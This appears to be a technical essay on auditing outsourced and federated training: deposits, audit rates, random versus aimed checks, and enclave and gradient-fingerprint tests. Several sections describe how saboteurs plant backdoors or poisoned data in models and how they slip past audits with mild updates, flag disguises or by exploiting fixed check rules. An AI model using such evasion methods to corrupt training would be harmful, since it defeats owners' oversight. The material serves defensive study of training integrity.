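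An attacker can also register many names at once. If each new name starts at a tenth of the normal weight, 500 of them have as much weight as 50 established workers. Lowering the starting weight to a hundredth raises the number needed to 5,000, which is no obstacle if names are free. To make penalties work in an open community, the owner has to limit each participant to one name or make every new name expensive, for example by requiring a deposit.

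## What audit rate deters a worker who wants to save money?

A deposit makes new names expensive and gives each worker something to lose. The threat of losing it matters most for workers who skip computation to save money rather than to harm the model. The owner doesn't have to catch them every time, as long as cheating earns less on average than honest work.

### The condition for honest work

Suppose a worker gets R for an update, has put down a deposit D, and can save s by submitting a fake instead of computing the update. If an audit exposes the fake, which happens with probability vd, the worker loses both the pay and the deposit. Faking the update therefore gains s and costs vd(R + D) on average. A worker who cares only about average earnings will compute honestly if

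vd(R + D) > s

Suppose an update costs 1 to compute, a fake saves all of that (s = 1), and the pay is 1.2. At vd = 0.09, R + D has to exceed 11.1, so the deposit has to be above about 9.9. Without a deposit, vd would have to exceed 0.83, so at d = 0.9 the owner would have to audit 93% of updates. The detection rate for this kind of worker is probably higher than 0.9, since the audit by Su and colleagues caught every crude attempt to save work.

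If audits sometimes reject honest updates, the honest worker also risks losing R + D, with probability vr. Only the difference between the two risks deters cheating:

v(d − r)(R + D) > s

At r = 1.1%, the necessary deposit rises only from 9.9 to about 10.05. False rejections matter more because they make honest work less attractive. If an honest provider fails the audit of a whole job 0.5% of the time, as Su and colleagues assume, and forfeits 11.1 times the job's cost each time, it loses an average of 0.056 times the job's cost per job, over a quarter of its profit of 0.2.

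### Fewer audits, larger deposits

Rearranging the first condition gives the deposit needed to deter cheating, D > s/(vd) − R. The table uses the same pay and saving, with d = 0.9. Its last column applies them to a week's work on a machine that rents for $1.21 an hour, the price Dolatabadi and colleagues quoted. The owner pays for and audits the week's work as a single unit.

| Audit rate v | Smallest deposit, as a multiple of the computing cost | Deposit for a week's work |
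|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 109.9 | $22,300 |
| 0.05 | 21.0 | $4,270 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | $2,010 |
| 0.25 | 3.2 | $660 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | $210 |
| 1 | 0 | $0 |

Halving a low audit rate roughly doubles the deposit. An honest worker gets the deposit back, so the cost is having the money tied up. At 10% interest a year, a $2,010 deposit costs about $4 for the week, or 2% of the computing cost. A company would hardly notice the $4, but someone with a good graphics card and no savings cannot pay the deposit to take the job. Large deposits exclude many of the people whose idle hardware made outside training attractive. Workers must also trust the owner not to invent a failed audit to keep the money.

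Workers can have more to lose than a deposit. In *TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems* (2021), they risk losing the benefit of staying in the system and sharing the trained model. Losing selection weight is a similar deterrent because it means losing future work. If a worker makes a profit of 0.2 per update, it would have to expect about 50 more updates for a ban to deter it as much as a deposit of 9.9.

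### Faking part of a job

An owner can deter cheating more effectively with the same number of replays by auditing a few stages of every job and paying only at the end. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyzed this approach in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, for blockchains on which model training would replace the puzzles that Bitcoin miners solve. As in the audits of Su and colleagues, the worker first commits to the saved weights from all N stages of a job, and an auditor then replays n of the stages at random. If any replayed stage fails, the worker loses the pay for the whole job.

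If the worker fakes a share x of the stages, it passes with probability at most (1 − xd)ⁿ, the formula that also appeared in *GOAT*. Let M be the cost of computing the whole job. Faking saves xM, so honest work pays better if

(1 − (1 − xd)ⁿ)(R + D) > xM

The left side rises fastest when x is small and then levels off, so if the condition holds for a worker who fakes everything (x = 1), it holds for every smaller share. With R = 1.2M and d = 0.9, a single audit and no deposit are just enough, because 0.9 × 1.2M is 1.08M, slightly more than the M saved by faking everything. One audit in a job of 1,000 stages is an audit rate of 0.1%. If the owner paid for each stage separately, the same rate would require a deposit of about 1,110 times the cost of a stage.

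A worker who fakes one of the 1,000 stages now risks the pay for all of them. The withheld pay acts as a deposit that builds up as the worker completes stages, so the worker needs no savings but must wait to be paid.

Zhao and colleagues also cover a harder case, in which several workers race to finish the same job and only the first gets paid. Cutting corners then saves money and improves the chance of winning. Let λ be an upper limit on how quickly that chance falls, in relative terms, as the worker does more of the job honestly. If there is no race, λ is 0. Without a deposit, honest work is the best choice if the pay is slightly more than enough to make it profitable and n is at least as large as both

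2(1 + λR/M)/d and 2 ln(NR/M)/d

With a deposit, honest work only has to be profitable, and n has to exceed both M/(dD) and λ/d.

For a job with 1,000 stages, pay of twice the computing cost, d = 1/2 and no race, these conditions are met by auditing 31 stages without a deposit, or two with a deposit equal to the pay. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With no race, the simpler condition above shows that two audits are enough even without a deposit. The number of audits grows slowly with the length of the job. At d = 1/2, a job with a thousand times as many stages needs only about 28 more audits.

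In their 2024 experiments with small image classifiers, Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 stages, five auditors, no deposit, and the same pay of twice the computing cost. Honest training was the most profitable choice even when each auditor checked only one stage. When each auditor checked ten or more stages, workers who honestly trained less than 90% of the job lost money.

Whether faking a stage is profitable depends on how the auditors' verdicts determine the worker's pay. Suppose each of five auditors checks 50 stages and the worker fakes one, with d = 1/2. Each auditor then has a one in 40 chance of catching the fake, but the chance that at least three catch it is only 0.015%. If rejecting the work required a majority and approval brought full pay, the worker would profit from faking a stage. Zhao and colleagues therefore pay the worker in proportion to the number of auditors who approve.

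A worker who fakes an entire job also finishes almost immediately and can start another. Cao, Doger and Ulukus (2025), in *SEDULity*, use the same bound on passing but compare earnings per unit of time. A completely fake job then has to lose money on average, because even a small profit would add up quickly. If honest work is profitable and n is at least 2, they show that a sufficient deposit is

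D/R ≥ (1 − d)ⁿ / (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ)

For d = 1/2, this is 1/(2ⁿ − 1), or a third of the pay for two audits and 3.2% for five. A perfect test needs no deposit. Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 workers with jobs of about 1,000 stages, without any training. With five audits per job and no penalty, workers who faked everything earned more than some who faked only part, and only the delay in registering for new jobs limited how often they could try. By the formula, a penalty of 5% of the pay removes the incentive to cheat.

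These results assume that audits never reject honest work. Zhao and colleagues fix the random seeds to make replays match, but this isn't enough when the worker and auditor use different GPUs. If an auditor checks 50 stages and the chance of wrongly rejecting each one, r, is 0.1%, an honest worker has a 4.9% chance of losing the pay for the whole job. When the pay R is 1.2 times the cost of honest work M, this risk would reduce the worker's expected profit by about 29%.

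### Workers who differ

Workers have different costs, so the same audit rate may deter one but not another. *A Game Theory Reward Model for Federated Learning with Probabilistic Verification* (Auricchio, Clough and colleagues, 2025) studies a central server whose clients may free-ride. The server can demand proof of training, but generating, sending and checking a proof is expensive, so it asks only some clients for one in each round. It chooses the reward and a separate audit probability for each client.

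Auricchio and colleagues find the rewards and probabilities that minimise the server's total cost while making participation worthwhile and honest training each client's best choice. Every client trains in the resulting equilibrium. In their experiments on several datasets, these rewards and probabilities minimised the cost without slowing training.

The server has to choose pay and audit rate together to meet the deterrence condition. If it pays R = 2 each round and takes no deposit, deterring a client who can save 1.1 requires an audit rate above 61% at a detection rate of d = 0.9, while 28% is enough for one who can save 0.5. Higher pay allows fewer audits but, unlike a deposit, it is an expense for the server. For a client who can save 1, auditing a tenth of the time would require pay of 11.1. If an audit costs as much as the training, it is cheaper to audit every update. If it costs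 four times as much, the cheapest combination is to pay about 2.1 and audit 53% of the time.

Workers may also overstate how much they have done. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses this for claims such as welfare applications, but the same calculation applies to training. Suppose half the workers do a small job paid at 1 and half do a large one paid at 2. Falsely claiming the large job gains a worker 1, and a worker who is caught loses 4. Everyone will claim the large job if the owner audits less than a quarter of those claims, and everyone will tell the truth if the owner audits more than a quarter.

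In this example, the owner's payoff is 0.25 at an audit rate of exactly a quarter if workers choose the outcome that is worst for the owner, but almost 1.875 just above that rate. An owner should therefore leave a margin above the threshold. Das and colleagues also show that the necessary audit rate is inversely proportional to the penalty, so doubling what a caught worker loses halves the rate.

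If the audit budget is fixed, too many false claims can overwhelm it. The full version of *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das et al., 2026) notes that everyone claims the highest type if the budget is too small. With 1,000 workers like those in the example above and 200 audits, the owner can audit 40% of large claims if only the 500 honest claimants ask for the higher pay, which is enough to deter lying. If all 1,000 ask for it, the same budget covers only 20% of claims, and lying becomes profitable. Preventing this takes at least 250 audits, twice the 125 needed to deter lying when only the honest claimants ask for the higher pay.

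For some mixes of claimants, Das and colleagues find it cheaper to tolerate false claims than to audit them. This result may not carry over to training, where a false claim also puts a bad update into the model. Das and colleagues assume that an audit always exposes a false claim, and leave imperfect audits to future work.

### Paying the auditor to keep checking

If the owner hires someone else to do the audits, the auditor may want to save money too. When audits deter cheating, workers do every job honestly and every proper check ends in a pass. An auditor who reports a pass without checking gives the same answer at no cost. But once auditors stop checking, workers can cheat again. This is the verifier's dilemma.

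Zhao and colleagues prove that if auditors report only "pass" or "fail" and checking costs anything, then under any payment scheme someone gains by deviating when everyone else is honest. A bonus for catching cheats doesn't solve this, because the auditor seldom collects it once cheats become rare. If checking a stage costs 1 and the bonus is 100, the auditor stops checking once fewer than one stage in a hundred involves cheating. *SettleFL* (2026), a payment system for federated learning, rewards honest checkers with the cheat's forfeited deposit. By its payoff formulas, checking earns more than doing nothing only when there is a forfeited deposit to collect.

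Liu and Zeng (2025), in *Games in Public Announcement*, calculate what happens instead, for blockchain systems that accept a batch of transactions unless someone challenges it. With one auditor, both sides end up acting at random. Applied to training, with a test that never misses, the auditor checks with probability s/(R + D), just often enough to make the worker indifferent between cheating and honest work. The worker cheats with probability

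c / (gD − f)

where c is the cost of checking, g the share of the deposit that goes to a successful auditor, and f the fee for approving an update. With D = 10, g = 1/2 and c = f = 1, the auditor checks 9% of updates and the worker fakes 25%. Raising the deposit to 100 lowers these figures to 1% and 2%, because catching a cheat becomes so profitable. Adding a second auditor may not help much, since in one possible equilibrium it never checks and relies on the other.

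Planted errors give auditors something to find even when workers are honest. If one audit in ten contains a fake planted by the owner, an auditor who skips the check has a one in ten chance of approving a fake. The deterrence condition then applies to the auditor, who needs a deposit above 8.8 if an audit costs 1 and pays 1.2. The owner wastes a tenth of its audits on fakes, which is about 1% of the training cost if it replays a tenth of the updates.

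The fakes have to look like real work, which is harder for long training jobs. Zhao and colleagues point out that a convincing fake job has to contain a lot of honest computation, while an auditor can expose a mostly fake one by checking a single stage and then skip the rest. They instead plant harmless "flags" in real jobs. The worker trains most stages with the standard random seed and the flagged ones with either of two alternative seeds. It commits to the list of flags in advance and reveals the list only after the auditors have reported. An auditor can find a flag only by replaying the stage, and earns a bonus for each one found.

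This has two drawbacks. First, it weakens the audit. If a replay with the standard seed fails, the auditor tries one of the alternatives and, if that also fails, reports the other without trying it. A fake stage disguised as a flag therefore goes undetected half the time, which is why d is 1/2 in the calculations above.

The other cost is the auditors' pay. With a fifth of the stages flagged, checking 50 of 1,000 stages took an auditor 6.1% of the training time, or about 31% for all five. To guarantee honest checking, Zhao and colleagues require a bonus for each flag found of at least 11 times the cost of computing a stage. An auditor finds ten flags on average and so earns at least 11% of the training cost. Five auditors earn at least 55%, more than half the cost of replaying the whole job. A single auditor would be much cheaper, but the owner would have to trust that the worker isn't telling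 it where the flags are. Zhao and colleagues leave such collusion to future work.

### When sabotage pays

Deterrence works by making cheating unprofitable, so it depends on what the worker stands to gain. Suppose that the worker also receives an outside benefit B if a malicious update gets through, for example from someone who wants a backdoor in the model. It gains B with probability 1 − vd, so the condition becomes

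vd(R + D) > s + (1 − vd)B

At vd = 0.09, every extra dollar of outside benefit adds about $10 to the required deposit. If a backdoor is worth $100,000 and takes one update, each worker would have to deposit more than $1 million. Auditing every update at d = 0.9 would still require a deposit of about $11,000 to deter the same backdoor, because a tenth of malicious updates would pass. If workers can afford a deposit of at most 20 times the cost of an update, an outside benefit equal to the cost of one update is enough to make sabotage worthwhile at vd = 0.09.

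Attacks that need several updates are easier to deter, provided one catch lets the owner undo the entire attack. For the same $100,000 and vd = 0.09, ignoring the worker's pay and savings, the deposit would have to exceed $218,000 for an attack of four updates, $17,900 for 20, and about $1,000 for 49. The language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted took about four updates.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and cite a 2024 report that ByteDance was seeking $1.1 million in damages from an intern over an attack on its model training. Their guarantee against saboteurs covers only large attacks. An auditor who checks 50 of 1,000 stages is guaranteed at least a 99% chance of catching a worker only if the worker corrupts more than 184 stages. In their experiments, a stage was a full pass through the training data, so a single corrupted stage could contain many malicious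 steps. If the worker disguised that stage as a flag, all five auditors would miss it 88% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest first checking the stages with unusually large weight changes.

In Liu and Zeng's model, the auditor checks more often when the prize is larger. With a deposit of 10, an honest profit of 0.2 and a prize of 100, it checks 91% of the time. An auditor on a blockchain can adjust its rate this way because it can see how much money is at stake, but a saboteur has no reason to reveal what a backdoor is worth. Raising the deposit for everyone can backfire, because it drives away honest workers with little money while a well-funded saboteur can still afford it.

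## Should audits be random or aimed?

Deposits may not stop a saboteur with enough money, so the owner has to catch as much sabotage as possible with a limited number of audits. Random audits give every update the same chance of being checked, so an attacker can't pick one that is safe to corrupt. But most of these audits check honest work. If ten of 1,000 updates are malicious, 100 random audits check only one of the ten on average.

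In an aimed audit, the owner chooses which updates to check using a signal, such as the size of an update or the worker's record. If eight of the ten malicious updates are among the 100 that look most suspicious, an owner who audits those 100 will check all eight. The same 100 audits will find nothing if the attacker knows what looks suspicious and avoids it.

### Commit first, draw afterwards

Whether audits are random or aimed, the worker has to commit to its results before anyone chooses which steps to check. Otherwise it could cheat only on steps that won't be checked, or redo the chosen steps correctly before the audit.

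In the protocol that Xia and colleagues propose, the provider seals its records at the end of training. The auditor then waits for the next value from a public beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at regular intervals, and computes

seed = hash(beacon value, fingerprint of the records)

The seed determines which steps the auditor replays. If the seed were the fingerprint alone, the provider could change a meaningless detail in its records, compute the new fingerprint and see which steps it selects. Even if an audit exposes the cheating nine times in ten, the provider would need only about ten attempts to find a selection that misses every fake. The beacon prevents this search because its random value doesn't exist yet when the provider has to commit.

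A public seed also protects workers, who can recompute the selection and confirm that the owner didn't single them out. The prototype Xia and colleagues tested lacks this protection because it draws the seed from the auditor's own random numbers.

The same order is common outside machine learning. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the example of election audits, where officials fix the list of ballots before they draw a sample from a public seed. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a paper on regulating AI systems in use, describes a variant in which the auditor draws the sample first, publishes only a commitment to it, and reveals it once the results are in, so neither side can adjust to the other. This works only if the audited party can't see the checks as they happen.

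*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) includes an audit schedule that the auditor draws at random but discloses in advance, and notes that it creates no strategic surprise. A fixed rule such as "replay the largest update" has the same weakness because it involves no randomness.

### Checking the largest updates

That fixed rule comes from Proof-of-Learning. In each epoch (one pass through the training data), the verifier ranks the changes between consecutive saved weights by size and replays the Q largest. Jia and colleagues justify this by arguing that honest updates tend to be small, because large ones overshoot, and that a forger's shortcuts usually leave large jumps.

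A 2021 test of the rule used a forger who has somebody else's finished model and wants to pass it off as their own. The forger trains a new model briefly from scratch, fine-tunes the finished model for one epoch, and joins the two training logs. Every step is genuine except the one where the logs meet, where the weights jump about as far as the distance between two unrelated models.

The run had 200 epochs of 390 steps. Replaying the largest update in each epoch takes 200 steps and is certain to include the jump. Replaying 200 random steps has a 1 in 390 (0.26%) chance of finding it. For a 90% chance, the verifier would have to replay about 70,000 of the 78,000 steps. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), a blog post about the work, says that checking the top one or two steps per epoch was enough against the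 forgeries it considered.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a forger who knows Q could get around the rule by making Q genuine updates in every epoch with an enormous learning rate. These would use up all the checks, so the jump would go unexamined. They suggest raising Q, adding some random checks, or occasionally testing the model's performance, since such large updates would probably damage it.

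The rule also works poorly against backdoors. With Q = 2, 388 of the 390 steps in each epoch have no risk of an audit. An attacker who keeps each malicious update mild can stay among those 388 and repeat the attack indefinitely.

### Sampling the blocks that an attack must touch

AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, lets the client choose what to audit based on the attack it fears. It divides a fine-tuning run into blocks, each covering a group of layers over a group of steps, such as four layers over eight steps. The provider commits to the values at the edges of every block, and the client can have any block recomputed separately.

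The formula given earlier for a fixed number of audits applies here, with blocks in place of steps. If the attack corrupts k blocks and the client audits a random share v of the grid, the chance of detection is roughly 1 − (1 − v)ᵏ. The result depends on the smallest number of blocks the attack has to corrupt. A provider who skips half the training steps corrupts half the grid, while one who alters a tenth of the weights at a single step may corrupt only one block.

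When training data is poisoned, the first layers receive text that differs from the agreed text, but every later layer computes correctly from what it receives. Auditing a later block therefore finds nothing wrong. To detect poisoned data, the client should check only the input blocks, which contain the first layers.

The table gives the paper's calculated detection rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 2,048 examples. The larger blocks cover four layers and eight steps. The smaller blocks cover four layers and four steps for poisoning, and two layers and eight steps for the other attacks.

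| Attack | Blocks audited | Detection, larger blocks | Detection, smaller blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip half the steps | 5%, any | 99.3% | not given |
| Skip a quarter of the steps | 5%, any | 87.3% | not given |
| Poison 10% of examples | 20%, any | 35.9% | 59.0% |
| Poison 10% of examples | 10%, input only | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| Replace all layers | 20%, any | 87.3% | 98.0% |
| Replace 75% of layers | 20%, any | 79.6% | 94.9% |
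| Alter 20% of weights | 30%, any | 51.4% | 76.3% |
| Alter 10% of weights | 50%, any | 50.0% | 74.9% |

The input-only figures look better than they are. With the larger blocks, the poisoning affects only two input blocks, so auditing a tenth of the input blocks would detect it only about 19% of the time. The published 97.8% is correct only if "10%" means a tenth of all blocks in the grid, which is more than four-fifths of the input blocks. Aiming audits at input blocks still raises detection from 35.9% to 97.8% with half as many audits.

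In another example, 10% does mean a tenth of the input blocks. The backdoor in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* used 1,401 poisoned examples, which fill at least 22 blocks of four steps each. Auditing a tenth of the input blocks gives a 90% chance (1 − 0.9²²) of catching one attack of that size. Smaller attacks are harder to catch. The language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted took about four poisoned batches, which could fit into a single block, and the same audit would then have a 10% chance of catching it.

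Aiming audits at inputs also leaves the rest of the grid open to other attacks. *Trusting What You Cannot See* relies on the provider not knowing the client's priorities when it commits. That is reasonable for a single job, but a provider who works for the same client repeatedly could learn those priorities.

### Checking only some iterations

Gupta and Vaidya (2019), in *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, vary the audit rate over time. Many workers compute gradients in parallel on data that the owner assigns, and up to f of them, fewer than half, may send arbitrary values. Normally one worker computes each gradient. With probability v, the owner checks an iteration by giving every data point to f + 1 workers. At least one of them is honest, so any false gradient will cause a disagreement. The owner then has f more workers repeat the computation,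 finds the right answer by majority vote and removes the workers that sent false gradients.

Gupta and Vaidya define computation efficiency as the number of gradients used for the update divided by the number the workers compute. An ordinary iteration has an efficiency of 1. A checked one takes at most 2f + 1 copies of each gradient, so its efficiency is at least 1/(2f + 1). The expected efficiency is therefore at least

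(1 − v) × 1 + v × 1/(2f + 1) = 1 − v × 2f/(2f + 1)

With ten dishonest workers and v = 0.1, the formula gives 0.905. The overall efficiency can be much lower, because the formula averages the ratios of different iterations rather than adding up the work. Over ten iterations, nine take one unit of work each and the checked one takes up to 21. The workers therefore do up to 30 units for ten useful ones, so the overall efficiency can be as low as a third. In general it is at least 1/(1 + 2fv). Even if all copies agree, each check takes 11 units and the overall efficiency is a half. If the owner recomputed the gradients itself, an option Gupta and Vaidya also mention, checking would add only 10% to the workers' one unit per iteration.

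Fewer checks mean more false updates. If each dishonest worker falsifies its gradient with probability a in each iteration, the chance that the owner uses at least one false gradient is

(1 − (1 − a)ᶠ) × (1 − v)

until the owner catches someone. For a = 0.1 and the same f and v, this is 59%. Each dishonest worker lasts about 100 iterations on average before a check catches it.

To balance the two aims, the owner chooses the v that minimises

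(1 − λ)(1 − expected efficiency)² + λ(chance of a false update)²

where λ is now a weight between 0 and 1. Gupta and Vaidya set it to 1 − e^(−loss), so that correct updates matter more when the model is performing badly. Writing A for 2f/(2f + 1) and B for 1 − (1 − a)ᶠ, the minimum is at

v = λB² / (λB² + (1 − λ)A²)

In the example, the owner would check 75% of iterations at a loss of 2, 23% at a loss of 0.5 and 5% at a loss of 0.1. Removing a dishonest worker lowers f, and v drops to zero once no dishonest workers are left.

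This schedule makes sense against sabotage that slows training. Gupta and Vaidya argue that a worker who eventually stops cheating does no lasting harm, because gradient descent recovers from any starting point. But a backdoor barely affects the loss and may survive for the rest of the run. The schedule audits less often as the loss falls, which is when honest training has the least time left to remove a backdoor.

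The weight also depends on the type of model. The language model that Dolatabadi and colleagues trained had a loss of 3.8 without any attack. At that loss, the same owner would check 95% of iterations.

### Cheap tests before expensive ones

Gupta and Vaidya also suggest checking unusual gradients and unreliable workers more often. This leads to a two-stage audit, in which the owner runs a test that takes little compute on every update, and a more compute-intensive test only on those that look wrong.

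*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage system for federated learning. In every round, the server measures how similar each client's model is in direction to the previous shared model and to the client's own last submission. If any similarity falls below a threshold, the server measures how far every client's model is from the previous shared model and discards the outliers. With the threshold at 0.5 and four malicious clients out of ten, the first stage was at least 93% accurate at detecting whether an attack was under way.

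The second stage is another statistical test, not a replay, so skipping it saves relatively little. The server must also prove to the clients that it ran the tests honestly. For an image classifier, these proofs take 37 seconds for the first stage and 63 for the second, so even a run with no alarms takes 37% of the full proving time. If the second stage replayed the entire update, the saving could be much larger.

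False alarms can also waste honest work. The server discards models whose distance is more than a set number of standard deviations above the average. Han and colleagues use half a standard deviation by default, a value they chose in tests with 40% malicious clients. If the first stage raises an alarm when all the clients are honest and the distances follow a normal distribution, the second stage will discard about 31% of the models. An owner who replays the suspicious updates before rejecting them avoids most of this waste.

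The low-compute test also needs a trustworthy standard of normal behaviour. Han and colleagues assume that at least half the clients are honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues' monitor compares each worker's results with running averages, but it must start with a warm-up phase that includes only honest workers.

The main weakness of aimed audits is that replay can catch only the malicious updates that the lightweight test flags. If the test flags 80% of them and replay catches 90% of those, the combined detection rate is 72%, but it falls to zero if the attacker can avoid the test altogether.

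### A random floor with extra audits

The remedy is to audit suspicious updates more often while still auditing some of the rest. Xia and colleagues do this with the provider's own logs. They score each step by how unusual its loss change and update size are, and put the highest-scoring steps into a suspicious group. They then audit some random steps from that group and some from the whole remaining run.

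Suppose there are N steps, H of them in the suspicious group, and the auditor makes s₁ audits within the group and s₂ elsewhere. If k steps are bad and k₁ of those are in the group, the chance of selecting at least one bad step is

1 − [C(H − k₁, s₁) / C(H, s₁)] × [C(N − s₁ − k, s₂) / C(N − s₁, s₂)]

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first fraction is the chance that the audits in the group all miss, and the second is the chance that the others miss too. In the earlier example of ten audits in 200 steps, five of them bad, uniform sampling selects a bad step 23% of the time. If the auditor instead puts 20 steps in the suspicious group and splits the audits equally, the chance is 65% when the group contains three of the bad steps, but only 12% when it contains none.

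Both outcomes are realistic. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the suspicious group contained nine of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only one of 15 skipped updates. Xia and colleagues then calculated how many audits each method needed for a 90% chance of selecting a bad step, and timed those audits on a smaller model. The mixed method took 49% and 67% less time than uniform sampling in two tests with altered learning rates, but 38% more time when all five skipped updates fell outside the suspicious group. Xia and colleagues used the locations of the bad steps to set these audit budgets, which a real owner couldn't do because they wouldn't know those locations.

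The provider also writes the logs and can report a normal loss for an abnormal step, which only a replay of that step would reveal. Random audits therefore matter, but this scheme can round their number down to zero. If an auditor wants a fifth of 4 audits to be random, the scheme rounds the suspicious group's share up from 3.2 to 4, leaving none to be chosen at random.

To apply this idea to updates as they arrive, suppose the owner receives 10,000 updates and can spend 10% of the training cost on audits. Replaying an update costs as much as computing it (c = 1) and catches a malicious one 90% of the time (d = 0.9). A cheap test costs 1% as much as computing an update and flags 500 of the 10,000. It flags each malicious update with 60% probability if the attack is visible, but never if the attack is hidden.

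- **Uniform.** The owner replays 1,000 random updates and doesn't use the cheap test.
- **Suspicion only.** The owner runs the cheap test, which costs as much as 100 replays, and replays the 900 most suspicious updates. Suppose that widening the group from 500 to 900 raises its share of visible malicious updates to 70%.
- **Mixed.** The owner runs the cheap test, replays all 500 flagged updates, and replays 400 of the other 9,500 at random, an audit rate of 4.2%.

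All three policies cost the same. The table shows the chance that every malicious update escapes, assuming independence.

| Policy | Visible attack, 10 updates | Hidden attack, 10 updates | Hidden attack, 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 39% | 39% | under 0.01% |
| Suspicion only | under 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed | 0.03% | 68% | 2.1% |

The mixed policy is almost as good as auditing by suspicion alone against the visible attack, and it still catches long hidden attacks. But it is worse than uniform sampling against a hidden attack of ten updates. For attacks of that length, it beats uniform sampling overall only if more than about 43% of them are visible.

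An attacker who knows the quick test will try to be in the hidden group, so that percentage may be low. But if the attacker has to make each update milder to avoid the test, it may need more updates. Once a hidden attack takes about 25 updates instead of ten, the mixed policy catches it as often as uniform sampling would catch the ten-update version. The owner should therefore first set the minimum rate of random audits, based on the shortest hidden attack it wants to stop, and aim only the remaining audits at suspicious updates.

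The owner also has to keep separate budgets for random audits and audits aimed at suspicious updates. Otherwise, workers could use up all the audits by submitting honest but odd-looking updates.

Random audits also let the owner estimate how common cheating is. In the mixed example, if 100 of the 10,000 updates belong to a visible attack, about 60 of them are among the 500 flagged updates. An owner who audited only the flagged updates would estimate that 12% of all updates are malicious, when the true figure is 1%. For a similar reason, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checks on whether people still understand research done by AI, recommends keeping some audits random so that auditors can track trends.

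## Can updates be audited when the training data stay private?

In federated learning the owner can't replay a step, because it doesn't have the client's data. Many systems hide the updates too, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from a gradient. Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. In a simple version, two clients agree on a secret random number, and one adds it to its value while the other subtracts it. If their values are 3 and 5 and the secret is 100, they send 103 and −95, and the server gets a total of 8. If one of the values is bad, the server can't tell which client sent it or remove it from the total.

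Filtering hidden updates is possible but slow. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, explain that a program comparing two hidden values must always do the worst-case amount of work, or its running time would reveal something about them. Their system therefore lets the server see every update. The system proves to outsiders that the server removed outliers and added up the rest correctly, but the proof doesn't cover how the clients trained.

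An audit could check whether a client did the computation it declared and whether its data were sound. A hospital that trains faithfully on mislabelled scans passes the first check but fails the second. When the owner supplies the data, a replay covers both, because a worker who substitutes poisoned examples gets a different result. When the data are private, the owner needs a separate check for each.

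### Tests inside the client's own hardware

The owner can put the auditor on the client's machine, inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, like the one in *GOAT*. Enclaves are too slow or too small for the whole training job, so the scheme in *TEE-based Selective Testing of Local Workers in Federated Learning Systems* (2021) has them recompute only a sample:

1. When a client joins, it puts down a deposit, and the enclave checks a digital signature on every training record.
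2. In each round, the enclave picks the record to train on at random, so the client can't choose a convenient one.
3. The client computes one stage of the training step, such as the pass through one layer, on its ordinary processor. It then commits to all n results.
4. The enclave picks a of the n results at random and recomputes them.
5. If every test in every stage passes, the enclave signs the update. The server accepts only signed updates, and a client that fails a test loses its deposit and its place in the system.

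If the client fakes m of the n results in a stage, the enclave catches it with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − a/n)ᵐ

With two tests on 1,000 results, half of them faked, the bound is 63%. Each test has an even chance of hitting a fake, so the true chance of hitting at least one is 75%, and the bound is conservative.

The paper uses this bound to work out the deposit that makes honest work pay. If computing the whole stage costs G, two or more tests are enough with a deposit of at least

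G / (1 − e^(−(a−1)))

For two tests, that is about 1.6 times G. With the exact detection probability, one test and a deposit slightly above G are enough, because a client that fakes a share x of the stage saves xG and a single random test catches it with probability x. G is small because it covers one stage of one step.

Sabotage is harder to stop this way. If a malicious client alters 1% of the 4,096 results in a large layer, two tests catch it about 2% of the time. A 90% chance of catching it would take roughly 220 tests.

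The enclave's tests take very little time, but building the commitments slows the client. On a desktop processor, a convolutional layer (the type used in image models) with a 256 × 256 input took 187 milliseconds to compute forwards and backwards, and the tests took 1 millisecond. Building the commitments raised the client's time to 258 milliseconds, an increase of 38%, compared with 61% for running everything in the enclave. For a fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the client took 2.8 times as long with the commitments, compared with 11 times as long for running everything in the enclave. These measurements are from 2021 and did not use a GPU, which would compute the layer much faster, so the commitments would probably add a larger percentage to the client's time.

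Testing fewer clients would save almost no work. A client has to commit before it learns whether the enclave will test it, so it builds the commitments every time.

The signatures also provide a check on the data, which the other methods below mostly lack. The paper's example is medical records signed by authorised staff. Requiring signatures keeps out invented records, but a hospital whose staff sign records with wrong labels would still pass. Most text and images on the internet are also unsigned.

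### Challenge gradients

The server can avoid using private data by asking clients to compute something on the server's own data. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026) describes a server that secretly draws 16 examples each round. Every client must return a fingerprint of the gradient these examples produce on the current shared model. The server computes the same gradient and checks each client's fingerprint against it.

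The method targets clients that alter their copy of the model to extract information about other participants' data. An altered model gives a different gradient, but an honest client's gradient can also differ slightly because of the same rounding differences that affect replay. The fingerprint therefore rounds each number in the gradient to a multiple of 1% of the gradient's average magnitude, groups the numbers into blocks of 256, and hashes each block. The client passes if no more than 5% of its blocks differ from the server's.

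Honest fingerprints differed in at most 3.2% of blocks across four different machines. In tests on small images, the attacks changed at least 65% of blocks. Using this measure, the server caught all 48 attackers and flagged none of the 320 honest results. The method also worked when 40% of clients were malicious, because the server compares each client with its own reference rather than with other clients.

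The test failed on GPUs because their fingerprints differed from those of ordinary processors in 1.6% to 87% of blocks. Clients therefore have to answer the challenge without a GPU.

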